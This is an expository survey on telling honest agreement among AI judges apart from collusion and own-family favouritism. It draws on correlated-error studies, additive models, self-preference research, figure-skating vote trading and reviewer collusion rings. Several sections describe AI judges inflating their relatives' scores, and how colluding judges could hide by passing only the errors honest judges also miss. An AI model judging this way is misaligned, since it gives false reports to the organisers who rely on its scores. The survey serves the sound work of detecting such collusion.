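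Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models had higher κ. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason for the trend. But the formula for chance agreement assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, so two models that choose the same tempting wrong option will look similar even if every competent reader would choose it too.

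More recent judges fit the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By Kish's formula, the three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Five much smaller models, each used with two prompts to make ten judges, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. An organiser who switches to more accurate judges may therefore see more false alarms about collusion, even though the judges make fewer errors.

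Judges can also err together because of their instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows up 84 errors that one automated judge, Decider Choice, made with high confidence. Three LLM judges repeated those errors in 218 of their 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. One explanation in the paper is that the wording of the marking criterion points clearly to one answer, so every judge that follows it is counted wrong when the human label differs. The shared errors would then be partly due to a mismatch between the criterion and the human labels.

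### When the judges review papers

Reviewing a scientific paper, unlike answering a multiple-choice question, requires judges to give scores and reasons. In *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Yuxiang Wei, Jonas Mueller and colleagues tested up to eight LLM reviewers from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences and compared them with the human reviewers on record. Each model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did, but all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their pooled reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised.

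The figure of 2.4 to 3.0 counts human reviewers and is based on agreement with other people's ratings, so it is not a number of Kish votes. The comparison is still more informative than Kohli's human estimate because its reviewers actually read the papers. But it measures agreement with people, so a good criticism that no human had thought of would not count in the models' favour.

Discussion did not correct the shared errors. The reviewers moved together through the authors' replies, the discussion and the final decision. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a related experiment in which nine AI decision-makers read the reviews of each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Organisers testing for collusion should therefore use the scores judges gave before reading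 one another's reviews.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

AI reviewers don't always agree, though. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. The correlation between two reviewers' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. A pair of colluders with a correlation of 0.6 would be among the most similar pairs in that group but unremarkable in some others. An organiser therefore has to measure honest agreement on the task in question rather than take a standard figure from the literature.

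### A hard question or a shared blind spot?

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to improve the null model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much depends on this choice. They reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a model from educational testing in which the probability of a correct response is

Φ(aθ + d).

Here θ is the ability of the model answering, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues then subtracted these predictions and measured the remaining correlation. When they gave all items the same d, most models looked strongly correlated, as in earlier work. Much of the correlation disappeared when they let d vary, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

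This seems to conflict with Kohli, who found that difficulty explained very little, but the two studies measured difficulty differently. Kohli based it on disagreement among people, while Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, an estimate based on their answers will classify a question as hard even if people find it easy, and the models' shared error will look like an effect of difficulty.

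A second experiment confirms that this can happen. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation among OpenAI's models when they estimated item difficulty from those models alone. As they added models from other developers and estimated difficulty again, the same OpenAI models began to look correlated. An item that fools only OpenAI's models looks hard when no other models are included, so their shared errors on it are expected. Adding models that answer it correctly makes it look easier, and the shared errors then count as excess correlation.

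They also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement. With three judges, there are eight possible combinations of right and wrong verdicts on an item. A null model with eight types of item, one for each combination, reproduces the data exactly and treats the judges as independent within each type. If the Ash and Birch judges from the earlier example agree to pass a wrong answer, this model classifies it as the type of answer that Ash and Birch both misjudge.

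The organiser therefore has to choose how flexible to make the null model. The test will flag honest judges who share a blind spot if the model is too simple, and it will miss colluders if the model is flexible enough to attribute their agreement to the questions. No statistical criterion settles this choice. The organiser has to decide which causes of agreement are innocent, then find data from judges who are subject to those causes and no others.

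### Choosing judges to compare with

Such reference judges need to have no reason to collude with the suspects or with one another, and they should be about as capable as the suspects. Hossain and colleagues found that, on the same pairs of answers, the most capable judges had an error correlation of 0.42 with capable judges from other companies, but only 0.07 with small, openly available models. An organiser who used the small models as the baseline would therefore find almost any honest pair of capable judges suspicious.

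Ancestry is harder to match, and the evidence on how much it matters is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family had an average error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Since family can matter a lot on some tasks, the organiser should match it where possible.

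Finally, the reference judges should mark the same items with the same instructions, because both can affect how much judges agree. Kohli's average correlation was 0.33 on one set of language items and 0.39 on another, and it rose from 0.39 to 0.46 when the models reasoned first.

With a good reference group, the test itself is simple. The organiser calculates the error correlation for the suspects and for every reference pair, then counts how many reference pairs are at least as correlated. If r of N pairs are, the p-value is

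(r + 1) / (N + 1).

Seven reference judges form 21 pairs, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/22, or about 0.045. A p-value of 0.001 would require at least 46 judges, more than most organisers will find if they insist on similar ability and ancestry. These p-values also overstate the evidence, because pairs that share a judge are not independent.

There is also a tension between the requirements. The judges most like the suspects are their close relatives, and a model that belongs to the same family as a candidate may have the same reason to favour it. One way around this is to use the suspects as their own reference. The organiser measures their correlation on work in which neither has an interest, and again on work where a favour would pay. Reference judges from other families mark both sets of work too, to show how much the correlation would have changed anyway because the items are different:

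excess = (suspects on the second set − on the first) − (reference judges on the second set − on the first),

where the second set is the work on which a favour would pay.

Ordinary similarity between the suspects cancels out as long as it is equally strong on both sets of work. This assumption would fail if the suspects tended to miss the same type of mathematical error and only one set contained such errors.

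### Favours that look like ordinary mistakes

Even with the right baseline, ordinary similarity between judges can hide a pact. If the typical pair, with an error rate of 32% each and 187 shared errors in 1,000 items, agreed to pass 50 wrong answers that both would otherwise have failed, their shared errors would rise to 237 and their error rates to 37%. But their correlation would rise only from 0.39 to 0.43, because two judges who make more errors are also expected to share more. If they agreed to pass 100 such answers, it would be about 0.46. Honest pairs in Kohli's panel had correlations as high as 0.60, so in either case the colluders would look like two honest but slightly weaker judges.

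Collusion among a few judges is also hard to detect from panel-wide averages. In a panel of ten, three colluders form only three of the 45 pairs of judges. If the correlation of each of those pairs rose from 0.21 to 0.81, the panel's average would rise only to 0.25. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority's decisions become less reliable. Kish's formula is useful for deciding how much to trust a vote, but it is a poor way to detect collusion.

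All of these calculations require gold labels, meaning known correct answers. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes an imaginary conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers. Unless the reviewers err independently, the pattern of nominations is equally consistent with experts accepting all 200 papers or none of them. Without gold labels, an organiser cannot tell whether the reviewers are agreeing on mistakes.

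Collusion is hardest to detect when the judges agree to pass only the kinds of wrong answers that honest judges of the same ability and lineage often miss. Their reports can then have the same distribution as those of an honest pair. When they do, no test that uses only the reports can distinguish the two pairs, however many items the organiser adds.

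## Does a judge favour its own model family, or is that family better?

A judge can favour its own model family without colluding with other judges, so an organiser needs to know how much family preference is normal before treating a generous score as a sign of collusion. This preference is hard to measure because a judge may give models from its own family high scores because they are better.

### Splitting a score into parts

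For a crossed design, where every judge scores every candidate, the usual tool is an additive model. It splits the score that judge j gives candidate c into four parts:

y(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here μ is the average of all the scores, a(j) is how much more lenient judge j is than the average judge, and b(c) is how much better candidate c does than the average candidate. The interaction, g(j, c), is what remains of the score after subtracting the other three terms. The a's and the b's each sum to zero, and the interactions sum to zero in every row and column. Family preference is a positive interaction on the diagonal of the table, where judge and candidate belong to the same family.

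In the example of Ash, Birch and Cedar, the nine scores average 58.1, the scores the Ash judge gave average 60.3, and the scores the Ash candidate received average 65.3. The model without an interaction therefore predicts that the Ash judge will pass 60.3 + 65.3 − 58.1, or about 67.6, of its own candidate's answers. It passed 72, so the interaction is 4.4.

| Interaction | Ash candidate | Birch candidate | Cedar candidate |
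|---|---|---|---|
| **Ash judge** | +4.4 | −1.2 | −3.2 |
| **Birch judge** | −0.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| **Cedar judge** | −3.6 | +0.8 | +2.8 |

The 4.4 is much smaller than the 12 wrong answers that the Ash judge passed, because those passes also raised the averages behind the prediction. They affect the other cells too, so in a small panel one judge's favouritism can make an honest judge look biased. The Cedar judge, for example, made no mistakes in marking Ash's answers, yet its interaction with its own candidate is 2.8. That figure would be 1.0 if the Ash and Birch judges had also passed only Ash's 60 right answers.

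### Along the row or down the column?

Awuni and colleagues applied this model to Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer got one point if the judge preferred it in both orders, and each answer got half a point if the judge's choice changed with the order. Since every comparison shares out exactly one point, each judge's average is 0.5, so no judge can be more lenient than another and all the a's are zero.

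The obvious way to look for family preference is to read along a judge's row and compare its support for its own family, f, with its support for the other three. Its support for its own family is 0.5 + b(f) + g(f, f). The b's and the interactions in a row each sum to zero, so its average support for the others is 0.5 − [b(f) + g(f, f)]/3. The difference between the two is

row difference = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)].

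This includes b(f), the quality of the family's answers. Reading down the candidate's column compares the same support with what the other three judges gave the same answers, which averages 0.5 + b(f) − g(f, f)/3. Now b(f) cancels:

column difference = 4/3 × g(f, f).

The table shows how much this changes the results. The row difference equals the column difference plus the quality term, 4/3 × b(f), apart from small discrepancies due to rounding.

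| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row difference | Quality term | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.058 | −0.026 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | −0.080 | 0.076 |

Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks neutral when each judge's ratings of its own family are compared with its ratings of the others (the rows), but they are equally biased when different judges' ratings of the same family are compared (the columns). Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so the row comparison exaggerated Qwen's preference for its own family and hid Yi's. Across the four families, the row difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the candidate. The average column difference, which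 Awuni and colleagues call the global lift, was 6.7 percentage points.

The column comparison is this simple only when judges cannot differ in leniency. With ordinary scores and n families, the column difference is n/(n − 1) × [a(f) + g(f, f)], so the more lenient a judge is, the more it appears to favour its own family. An organiser who collects pass-or-fail marks or scores out of ten therefore has to remove the judge's effect as well as the candidate's.

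### How solid is the lift of 6.7 points?

Awuni and colleagues ran a permutation test, shuffling the data prompt by prompt 5,000 times to break the link between the families of judge and candidate. The p-value for the global lift was 0.0002, about the lowest that 5,000 shuffles can give. Even after shuffling, Qwen's row difference averaged 0.084 and Yi's −0.080. This confirms that an organiser who tests row differences against zero will accuse judges of favouritism when their families' models are simply better.

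The low p-value means that these four judges would probably show the same preference on new prompts. It is much weaker evidence about other model families. When Awuni and colleagues shuffled the family labels instead, the p-value was 0.038. Four judges can be matched with four candidates in only 24 ways, so this test can hardly give a value below about 0.04, however strong the effect. The result also depends a good deal on the Qwen judge, without which the lift falls to 0.037.

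Noise may have hidden some of the preference. The judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Those pairs count as ties, so they add nothing to the lift. Among the pairs on which judges were consistent, the lift was 0.211, but that subset contains many more judgments from Qwen than from Gemma, so it isn't a corrected estimate for the whole panel.

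Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human opinion. Two annotators, who didn't know which model had written each answer, agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of those could be matched with verdicts from all four judges. In these pairs, sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of support by about 1.45, or by 1.47 after the researchers controlled for the human verdict.

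This is weaker support than it appears. Every judge in this design already sees the same answers, so adding a measure of answer quality should change little. A more worrying possibility is that judges are better at assessing their own family's work. If Ash's candidate solves a problem by an unusual but valid method, the Ash judge may be the only one to recognise that the answer is right, and its extra support would then be deserved. To rule this out, an organiser needs to know whether the extra support goes to right answers or wrong ones.

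### Using an outside score instead

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured quality directly. Nine models from four families answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained people scored each answer on the same scales. The researchers then fitted the regression

judge's score = α + δ(j) + β(j) × S + s(j) × own + f × family + η + error,

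where S is the average human score. The term δ(j) allows for a judge's leniency, β(j) for how closely it follows human opinion, and η for differences between the qualities being scored. "Own" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 when a different model from its family did. The coefficients s(j) and f therefore measure the extra points a judge gives to itself and to its relatives when human raters consider the answers equally good.

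GPT and Claude judges gave extra points to other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers. The two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The biases were small, but similar in size to the gap between good models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.

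Human scores can reveal a bias that every judge on a panel shares, which a crossed design cannot. If all the judges overrate Qwen, the additive model counts the excess as Qwen's quality. But errors in the human scores can make quality look like bias in the regression. Suppose one family's answers are 0.04 better, and random errors by the human raters make the estimated β half what it should be. The regression then attributes only 0.02 to quality and counts the other 0.02 as bias. The regression also assumes that people and judges have the same tastes. If a judge likes long answers more than people do and its own answers are long, the regression will count this as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that controlling for length barely changed their estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the human scores with the average scores of other AI judges, leaving out the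 family they used as the reference.

The two studies disagree about Llama, for which Awuni and colleagues found a small lift. Both results may be right, because the studies used different Llama models and tasks, and one used comparisons while the other used scores. The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, several generations before the judges in use at the end of 2026.

### Judges from 2026

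The best recent evidence comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its own model gave it from the average rank the other seven gave it. Leniency cannot affect this column comparison because every judge assigns the same eight ranks.

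On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight did this, but the gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

The study's other measures can easily mislead an organiser. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, which overstates its bias because the panel as a whole also ranked them first. Its column difference was 0.97, less than the average. In the scores, GPT-5.6 Terra's strict marking hid its preference for its own answers. It gave them 0.75 points out of 5 less than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

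Ansari and colleagues also compared judges' rankings of both models in their family with the rankings by judges from other families, and found a difference of 1.27 places. They caution that this average doesn't isolate preference for a relative, because it includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. Half of the rankings in the average are of a relative's answers, so it would have been about 0.6 if judges had shown no preference for relatives. The two averages together suggest that judges moved their relatives' answers up by a little over one place, almost as much as their own. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so some of these preferences may be medically justified.

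Other studies of 2026 models found smaller effects or none. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, fitted an additive model to verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own families. In *M-GATE* (2026), which tests translation, the effect was concentrated in the Google judge and was negligible or not statistically significant for the Anthropic and OpenAI judges. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found no sign of it in GPT-5.4, which scored GPT-5.5 at 52.6%, between the 51.2% and 55.2% given by judges outside the family.

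*GAUGE* (2026) compared two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Claude judge scored Claude agents higher than the GPT judge did, and this difference was 0.75 points larger, on a seven-point scale, than the same difference for other agents. With only two judges, this could be because Claude favours Claude agents or because GPT marks them down. Both judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

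In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), Claude's answers had a larger lead over those of a GPT-based agent under a GPT judge than under a Claude judge, which seems to be the reverse of own-family preference. Most of this difference disappears when the scores are compared as ratios. The GPT judge gave the two systems 54.7 and 36.5 points, a lead of 18.2 points, or 50%. The Claude judge scored both systems lower, at 39.4 and 27.2, a lead of 12.2 points, or 45%. The additive model counts a six-point difference between the leads as an interaction whether the scores are high or low, so an organiser should check that a result holds on other reasonable scales.

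Not all judges favour their own model. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that the more capable judges in that study were no less biased. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* also reanalysed tables from earlier research on whether models prefer AI-written text, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing.

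### Favouritism or familiarity?

None of these studies gave judges a partner to collude with, so coordination cannot explain the preferences observed. A simpler explanation is that judges favour text that resembles what they would have written. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a given judge.

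Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that judges assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters of each answer. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the answer came from their own family. Adding this measure to a regression that already controlled for quality and length reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In terms of odds, the advantage of sharing a family with the judge fell from 35% to 12%.

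This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this kind of regression, coefficients can change merely because another variable is added. Something else, such as a shared idea of what a good answer looks like, could also make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Awuni and colleagues suggest a better experiment that varies how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

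Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that familiarity alone does not explain why judges favour their own family. They asked 12 models whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to get the true answers. They counted only the tests that a program failed, so any extra support for a judge's own family was undeserved. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing programs as those of unrelated models, and 12 times as likely to pass those of its relative GPT-oss-120B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratios were 1.8 and 1.6, and for the largest Gemma model they were close to 1.

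The researchers then looked at the most predictable quarter of the programs for each of the nine judges for which they could measure this. If predictability explained the bias, judges should have treated their own programs like the others in that group, but they were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own. Whether a judge could identify its own work mattered more. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

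Even a bias towards answers known to be wrong may not be favouritism. If GPT-5 overlooks a bug when writing a program, it is likely to overlook the same bug when judging it, just as the Ash judge missed the division by zero. Pombal and colleagues compared programs within groups that were about equally hard for the 12 judges overall, and GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in most groups. But a program can be easy for the other judges and hard for GPT-5 because of the blind spot that produced the bug.

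*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer to the same question from another model of similar ability. Difficult questions confuse the judge in both cases, so only the excess counts as self-preference. This baseline attributes much of the apparent bias to uncertainty, almost 90% of it according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The baseline works less well if the judge's own answer reflects a specific misconception that the judge still holds and the other model's answer doesn't reflect.

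Chae and colleagues removed writing style as a factor by having ten models choose from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story elements, and the models then scored their own and one another's selections without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. But the average preference was only 0.003 points on a seven-point scale once the researchers had adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and had excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion.

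Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, because each model had recognisable tastes and its own selections should have seemed familiar to it, yet it did not prefer them. But we should expect the same result if judges respond to familiar wording, since every model was choosing from the same sentences. The experiment makes it less likely that judges generally favour their own choices, at least when they don't know whose work they are scoring, but it doesn't rule out a preference for their own prose.

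### Reading a positive diagonal

A crossed design can show that a judge supports its own family's answers more than the other judges do. That is enough to justify changing a panel so that the judge doesn't decide its family's prizes, even if the organiser doesn't know why the judge favours its family. In Awuni and colleagues' data, when one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel that represented all four families equally.

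Familiarity, a shared blind spot and deliberate inflation can all produce the same positive interaction, so accusing the judge of misreporting requires more evidence. Changing who stands to gain from the scores, as in the earlier example, can separate deliberate inflation from the other two. Another test is to rewrite all the answers in a neutral style, which should reduce a preference based on prose but leave deliberate inflation in place, provided the judge can still tell which candidate wrote each answer.

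The diagonal is also a poor place to look for a pact, because favours between families appear in other cells. When the Birch judge passes four of Ash's wrong answers, the resulting score of 64 becomes part of the baseline for Ash's column. Ash's column difference is then 72 − (64 + 60)/2 = 10. The difference would have been 12 if the Birch judge had marked honestly. Birch's help makes the Ash judge look less biased, which is part of what Ash gains from the pact.

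## How can an exchange of favours be told from favouritism?

If judges exchange favours, the scores they give to one another's candidates should depend on who can return the favour. Researchers have studied this most closely in figure skating, where judges from different countries mark one another's skaters.

### A compatriot on the panel

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to rank a Russian pair first. The French judge initially said that her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in return for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but she later withdrew the statement.

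Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, looked for exchanges of favours in judges' marks. A skater with a compatriot on the panel may get a higher mark from that judge than from the others, which is favouritism. The other judges may also mark the skater higher than they do when no compatriot is on the panel, which could be vote trading.

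*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) gives the sizes of the two effects, using data from 16 skating events in the 2000–01 and 2001–02 seasons. The data cover 2,976 performances, with a little over eight judges for each, and about 53% of skaters had a compatriot judge. Compatriot judges ranked skaters 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did, where the standard deviation measures how much judges differ over a single performance. A bias of that size is detectable in as few as 20 to 25 performances, but it accounted for only 25–30% of the skater's total advantage. The rest came from the other seven or eight judges on the panel, who each added about a third as much as the compatriot.

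Judges on the same panel can counteract one another's favouritism. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) reports that when a ski jumper's compatriot was on the panel, the other four judges marked the jumper slightly lower, which cancelled the compatriot's favour. Ski jumping's international federation selected the least biased judges for events such as the Olympics, while skating's national federations selected the most biased. A developer that could choose which of its models sat on a panel would likewise be tempted to choose the most biased ones.

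### Why one performance is not enough

The usual way to look for bias is to compare the judges of a single performance, but this understates the total advantage when judges trade votes. If the compatriot adds f points and each of the other n − 1 judges adds v points, then

compatriot's mark − average of the others = f − v,

rise in the panel's average = [f + (n − 1)v] / n.

Suppose eight judges would each give a skater 5.0 if none of them were the skater's compatriot. When one of them is, the compatriot gives 5.3 and the other seven give 5.1. The compatriot's mark is 0.2 above the others, which would raise the average by only 0.025 if that were the only bias. The average actually rises by 0.125, five times as much. If the other judges were as generous as the compatriot, comparing the compatriot's mark with theirs would show no bias.

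The column comparison for AI judges has the same weakness, so an organiser looking for favours between families needs to know how the Birch judge marks Ash when the two families cannot exchange favours.

### Hiding the marks

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped disclosing which judge had given which mark. In theory, this should make deals harder to enforce, because a judge can promise support, accept the favour and then mark honestly without the partner being able to check. A partner who knows this has less reason to make the deal. Secret ballots protect voters from outside pressure in a similar way. The ISU also began dropping some marks at random, so colluders needed a larger group to be certain of the result. When the ISU adopted a new scoring system in 2004, Sportcal reported that anonymity was meant to reduce the risk of outside influence on judges.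 The US skating association opposed anonymity because it would prevent outsiders from monitoring individual judges.

Zitzewitz could still measure the combined advantage by comparing a skater's average marks with and without a compatriot on the panel. In 23 events that kept the old scoring system but made marks anonymous, the advantage was 0.064 points on a 12-point scale, up about 20% from 0.053. It rose even though panels had grown from about eight judges to 11, which should have diluted the compatriot's own mark.

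The increase was not statistically significant. The standard errors of the two estimates are 0.043 and 0.035, so if the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.055, five times the difference. The data are compatible with anything from the advantage disappearing to tripling. They provide no evidence that anonymity worked, but are too imprecise to show that it made judging worse.

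Anonymity also prevented Zitzewitz from measuring how much of the advantage came from the compatriot and how much from the other judges, so he looked for indirect evidence. If only favouritism remained, one mark should have stood out above the others when a compatriot was on the panel. In the 23 events with the old scoring system, the gap between the highest and the median mark was no wider with a compatriot present. In 107 events with the new system, it was 0.22 points wider, but the spread of the middle half of the marks grew roughly in proportion. That suggests more disagreement across the whole panel rather than a single generous judge.

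He also found that, under the new scoring system, skaters scored 0.094 points higher when a compatriot was judging a different discipline at the same event, compared with 0.390 points higher when a compatriot was on their own panel. A trade between disciplines, like the one alleged in 2002, could explain the smaller advantage, but a judge's taste cannot, because the compatriot never marks the skater.

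The ISU kept the marks anonymous for more than a decade. Associated Press' *ISU rejects proposals to amend age limits* (2014) reports that the federation's congress voted down a proposal to end anonymity. The ISU ended the practice after the 2015–16 season.

### Better marks or better skating?

The comparison of marks with and without a compatriot judge assumes that skaters perform no better when one is on the panel. *Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) questions this. A federation whose skaters do well may earn the right to send a judge to a major championship, and may be keener to send one when it expects a good result. Skaters would then have compatriot judges more often when they are in good form, and the other judges' higher marks would be deserved.

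Liu and Shen analysed 206,983 sets of marks from 172 competitions in the ten seasons since anonymity ended. Before they controlled for form, the other judges' marks were higher by 0.270% of the scoring scale when the skater had a compatriot on the panel. After they controlled for factors such as past championship results, choreographer and starting position, the figure fell to 0.135% and was no longer significant. The effect remained significant only in the marks for overall qualities of the programme, such as composition. The compatriot's own bias remained strong, at 1.86%.

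If the 0.135% effect per judge is real, eight other judges would together contribute 1.08%, more than a third of the skater's total advantage. The new result covers a later period with different rules, so it does not show that the trading found in 2000–02 was an illusion. Zitzewitz also had some evidence against the explanation based on form. He would have expected better form to raise the points for the difficulty of a skater's programme, but under the system introduced in 2003, having a compatriot judge did not raise them.

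Even if the effect is real, the judges may not have traded favours. Liu and Shen point out that courtesy to a colleague would produce the same pattern, especially now that the ISU publishes each judge's marks by name.

Liu and Shen have better evidence that favouritism towards compatriots is partly strategic. In competitions with a random starting order, judges added 1.99% for a compatriot who skated first but only 1.29% for one who skated last. Neither taste nor familiarity should depend on the starting order, so at least a fifth of the average bias of 1.64% needs another explanation. They suggest that a judge marking an early skater doesn't yet know how much help the skater will need.

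Judges also appear to have reacted to one another. In the second rounds of events between 2018 and 2022, judges' bias towards their own skaters was larger by 0.42% of the scale when every close rival still to skate had a compatriot on the panel than when none did. The effect was absent in the next four seasons. A judge who reacts this way is still helping her own skater, whereas in an exchange of favours she would raise the marks of another judge's skater.

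### Finding rings before the reviews

Conference reviewers who want to trade favours must first be assigned one another's papers. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, so members of a ring can bid for one another's work. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether organisers could detect such rings from the bids and the lists of authors.

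They used real bids from a 2021 AI conference with 526 papers, and a partly synthetic dataset with 2,446. They assumed that the original bidders were honest, then chose groups of reviewers at random and added bids between them. For a ring of k reviewers, one measure of how heavily they bid on one another's work is

density = number of ordered pairs in which the first reviewer bid on the second's work / [k(k − 1)].

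The researchers then ran several algorithms that search for unusually dense groups. One looks for the group with the highest average number of links per member, and another compares the number of links in a group with the number expected if the links were rearranged at random.

Even when ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm across the two datasets returned a group that overlapped with the ring by only 31% on average (the number of reviewers in both groups divided by the number in either). Some rings were hard to find because honest groups of the same size had bid on one another's work just as heavily, presumably because people in a small field want to read one another's papers. But the algorithms also missed rings that were denser than any honest group of their size. The algorithms aren't given the number of colluders, so they can return a larger, looser group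 of honest reviewers instead of a small, dense ring.

In the real dataset, rings that no algorithm detected got a member assigned to review up to 30% of their papers, and up to 54% of the colluders had at least one paper reviewed by another member. In the other dataset, the maximums were 24% and 35%. These figures describe assignments, so they don't show how many papers a ring would get accepted. Jecmen and colleagues also left out information that could help detection, such as how well each paper matches a reviewer's own research.

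This method applies to AI judges only if they can choose what to judge. If the organiser assigns the work, there are no bids to examine, and the evidence has to come from the scores.

### Removing a group's reviews

Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, propose removing a suspected group's reviews and seeing what changes. The idea comes from auctions in which each bidder's payment depends on how the outcome would differ without that bidder. If a conference accepts w papers, the group's influence on its own papers is

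δ = 100 × (group's accepted papers with its reviews − group's accepted papers without them) / w.

A second measure is the total rise in the average scores of everyone else's papers when the group's reviews are removed. A third detects unusual disagreement among the reviewers of the group's papers. For each measure, the researchers repeat the calculation for 200 random groups of the same size. If r of them score at least as high as the suspects, the p-value is (r + 1)/201. The test flags the suspects if this is below 0.01, which happens only when at most one random group scores that high.

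Rabinovitz and colleagues tried this on scores from ICLR 2021, a large AI conference with 2,594 submissions, and on a smaller dataset with 136 reviewers. Because the ICLR reviewers were anonymous, the researchers assigned the reviews at random, made colluders 2.5 times as likely as chance to review one another's papers, and altered the colluders' scores. In the ICLR data, the measure of harm to other papers detected rings of about 20 members that marked down outsiders, while the measure of help to the ring's own papers detected rings only when they had about 50 members.

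That difference arises partly because a ring has fewer chances to promote its own members than to mark down competitors. At the assumed rate, a ring of 20 would write 60 to 80 reviews. Only one or two would be of its own members' papers, while dozens would give it a chance to mark down a competitor. The measure of harm never detected rings that only promoted their own members, whatever their size.

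The test also requires an honest majority. Larger rings are easier to find until they include about half of the reviewers. Beyond that point, most random groups contain many colluders too, and the ring's behaviour becomes the norm.

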